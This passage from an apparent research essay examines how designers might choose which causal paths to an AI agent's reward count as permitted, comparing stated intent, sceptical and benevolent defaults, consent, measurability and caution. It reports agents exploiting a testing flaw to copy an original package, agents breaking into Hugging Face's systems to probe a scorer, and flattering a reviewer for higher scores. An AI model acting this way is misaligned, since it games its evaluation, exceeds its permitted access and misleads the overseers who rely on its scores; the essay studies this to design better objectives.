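To exclude those points, the designer needs a node for what the agent knows about the grading. She also has to represent how the agent learned it, because reading the public instructions is legitimate and may convey some of the same facts. She can then cut the path through the private file and ask what the agent would have submitted without it. She may get a good answer if she can rerun the agent from a point before it opened the file, but otherwise she has to guess.

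OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example in which the reward clearly came through the submission. An agent had to recreate a software package. It exploited a flaw in its testing interface to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. If the causal graph doesn't represent where the submitted code came from, this would count as permitted work.

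The same investigation found serious misconduct that earned no reward by any path. Agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many already had the correct answer but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer made no such check, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores. A criterion based on actual effects on reward would therefore find no effect from this effort, however detailed the causal graph is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention would do better, because it uses the agent's own beliefs about what will raise its score.

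### Rules for choosing paths

The simplest rule is to follow the designer's stated intent. This works well for the July acts, since a designer who marks grading code as private has made her wishes clear. It helps less with the reviewer's note, because an instruction to "explain your work to the reviewer" permits an explanation without specifying how friendly it may be. The designer's intentions may also be bad, as when a company wants its recommender to be habit-forming.

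Stated intent also leaves out routes that nobody anticipated, so the rule needs a default. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical default, which treats every path as suspect unless it passes through an approved variable, and a "benevolent" one, which allows every path unless it passes through a flagged variable. Path-specific objectives that cut only the routes through listed delicate states follow the benevolent default. If the designer forgets that a cache of old results can affect the score, the path through the cache stays open. An agent trained to maximise its permitted effect has a reason to find such omissions, which favours the sceptical default for capable agents. But the sceptical default requires a list of every legitimate route, and an agent may discover a useful method that isn't on the list. Kilbertus and colleagues note that judging every path separately would be more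 thorough but tedious in practice.

Another rule is to ask whether the people whom a path affects would consent to it. The reviewer would presumably accept an explanation even if she knew exactly why the agent had sent it, but she might object to flattery designed to raise her score. This rule has the same weakness as the argument that department choice is fair because applicants make it themselves, since other influences may have shaped the choice. An agent can also influence consent. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he would agree to more conspiracy content. And the reviewer's consent may not be enough, because she might enjoy the flattery while her employer relies on her scores. For a path that runs only through software, the rule can at most refer to the people who depend on the result.

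A designer could instead draw only the distinctions she can measure. This would stop her from relying on a node such as "liking" when all she has is a single score. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly work with observable stand-ins for race or gender, such as a name, because it is easier to say what changing a name would involve. But measurability doesn't determine whether a path is acceptable. If the designer can't separate evidence from liking, she still has to permit or cut both together. The rule may also favour whatever the system already records. A reviewer's understanding is harder to log than test results, so an agent trained under this rule may get credit for passing tests but none for making its work understandable.

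The last candidate is to be cautious and cut any path whose status is in doubt. Mossé and colleagues mention that fairness researchers have developed methods for guarding against discrimination when they are unsure which causal graph is correct. A designer could similarly calculate an action's gain under every graph and choice of paths she finds plausible, and count only the lowest figure.

For the reviewer's note, suppose she is unsure whether to permit the reviewer's whole opinion or only the evidence. The lowest gain is 2 for either explanation and 0 for flattery, so the agent explains the strange line. If she also considers it plausible that the agent should have no influence on the reviewer at all, the lowest gain is 0 for every note. The result depends on which options she considers plausible, and deciding that requires the same kind of judgement as choosing the paths. Cutting a path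 can also do harm, because an agent that gains nothing from its note has no reason to correct the reviewer, who will go on marking down sound code.
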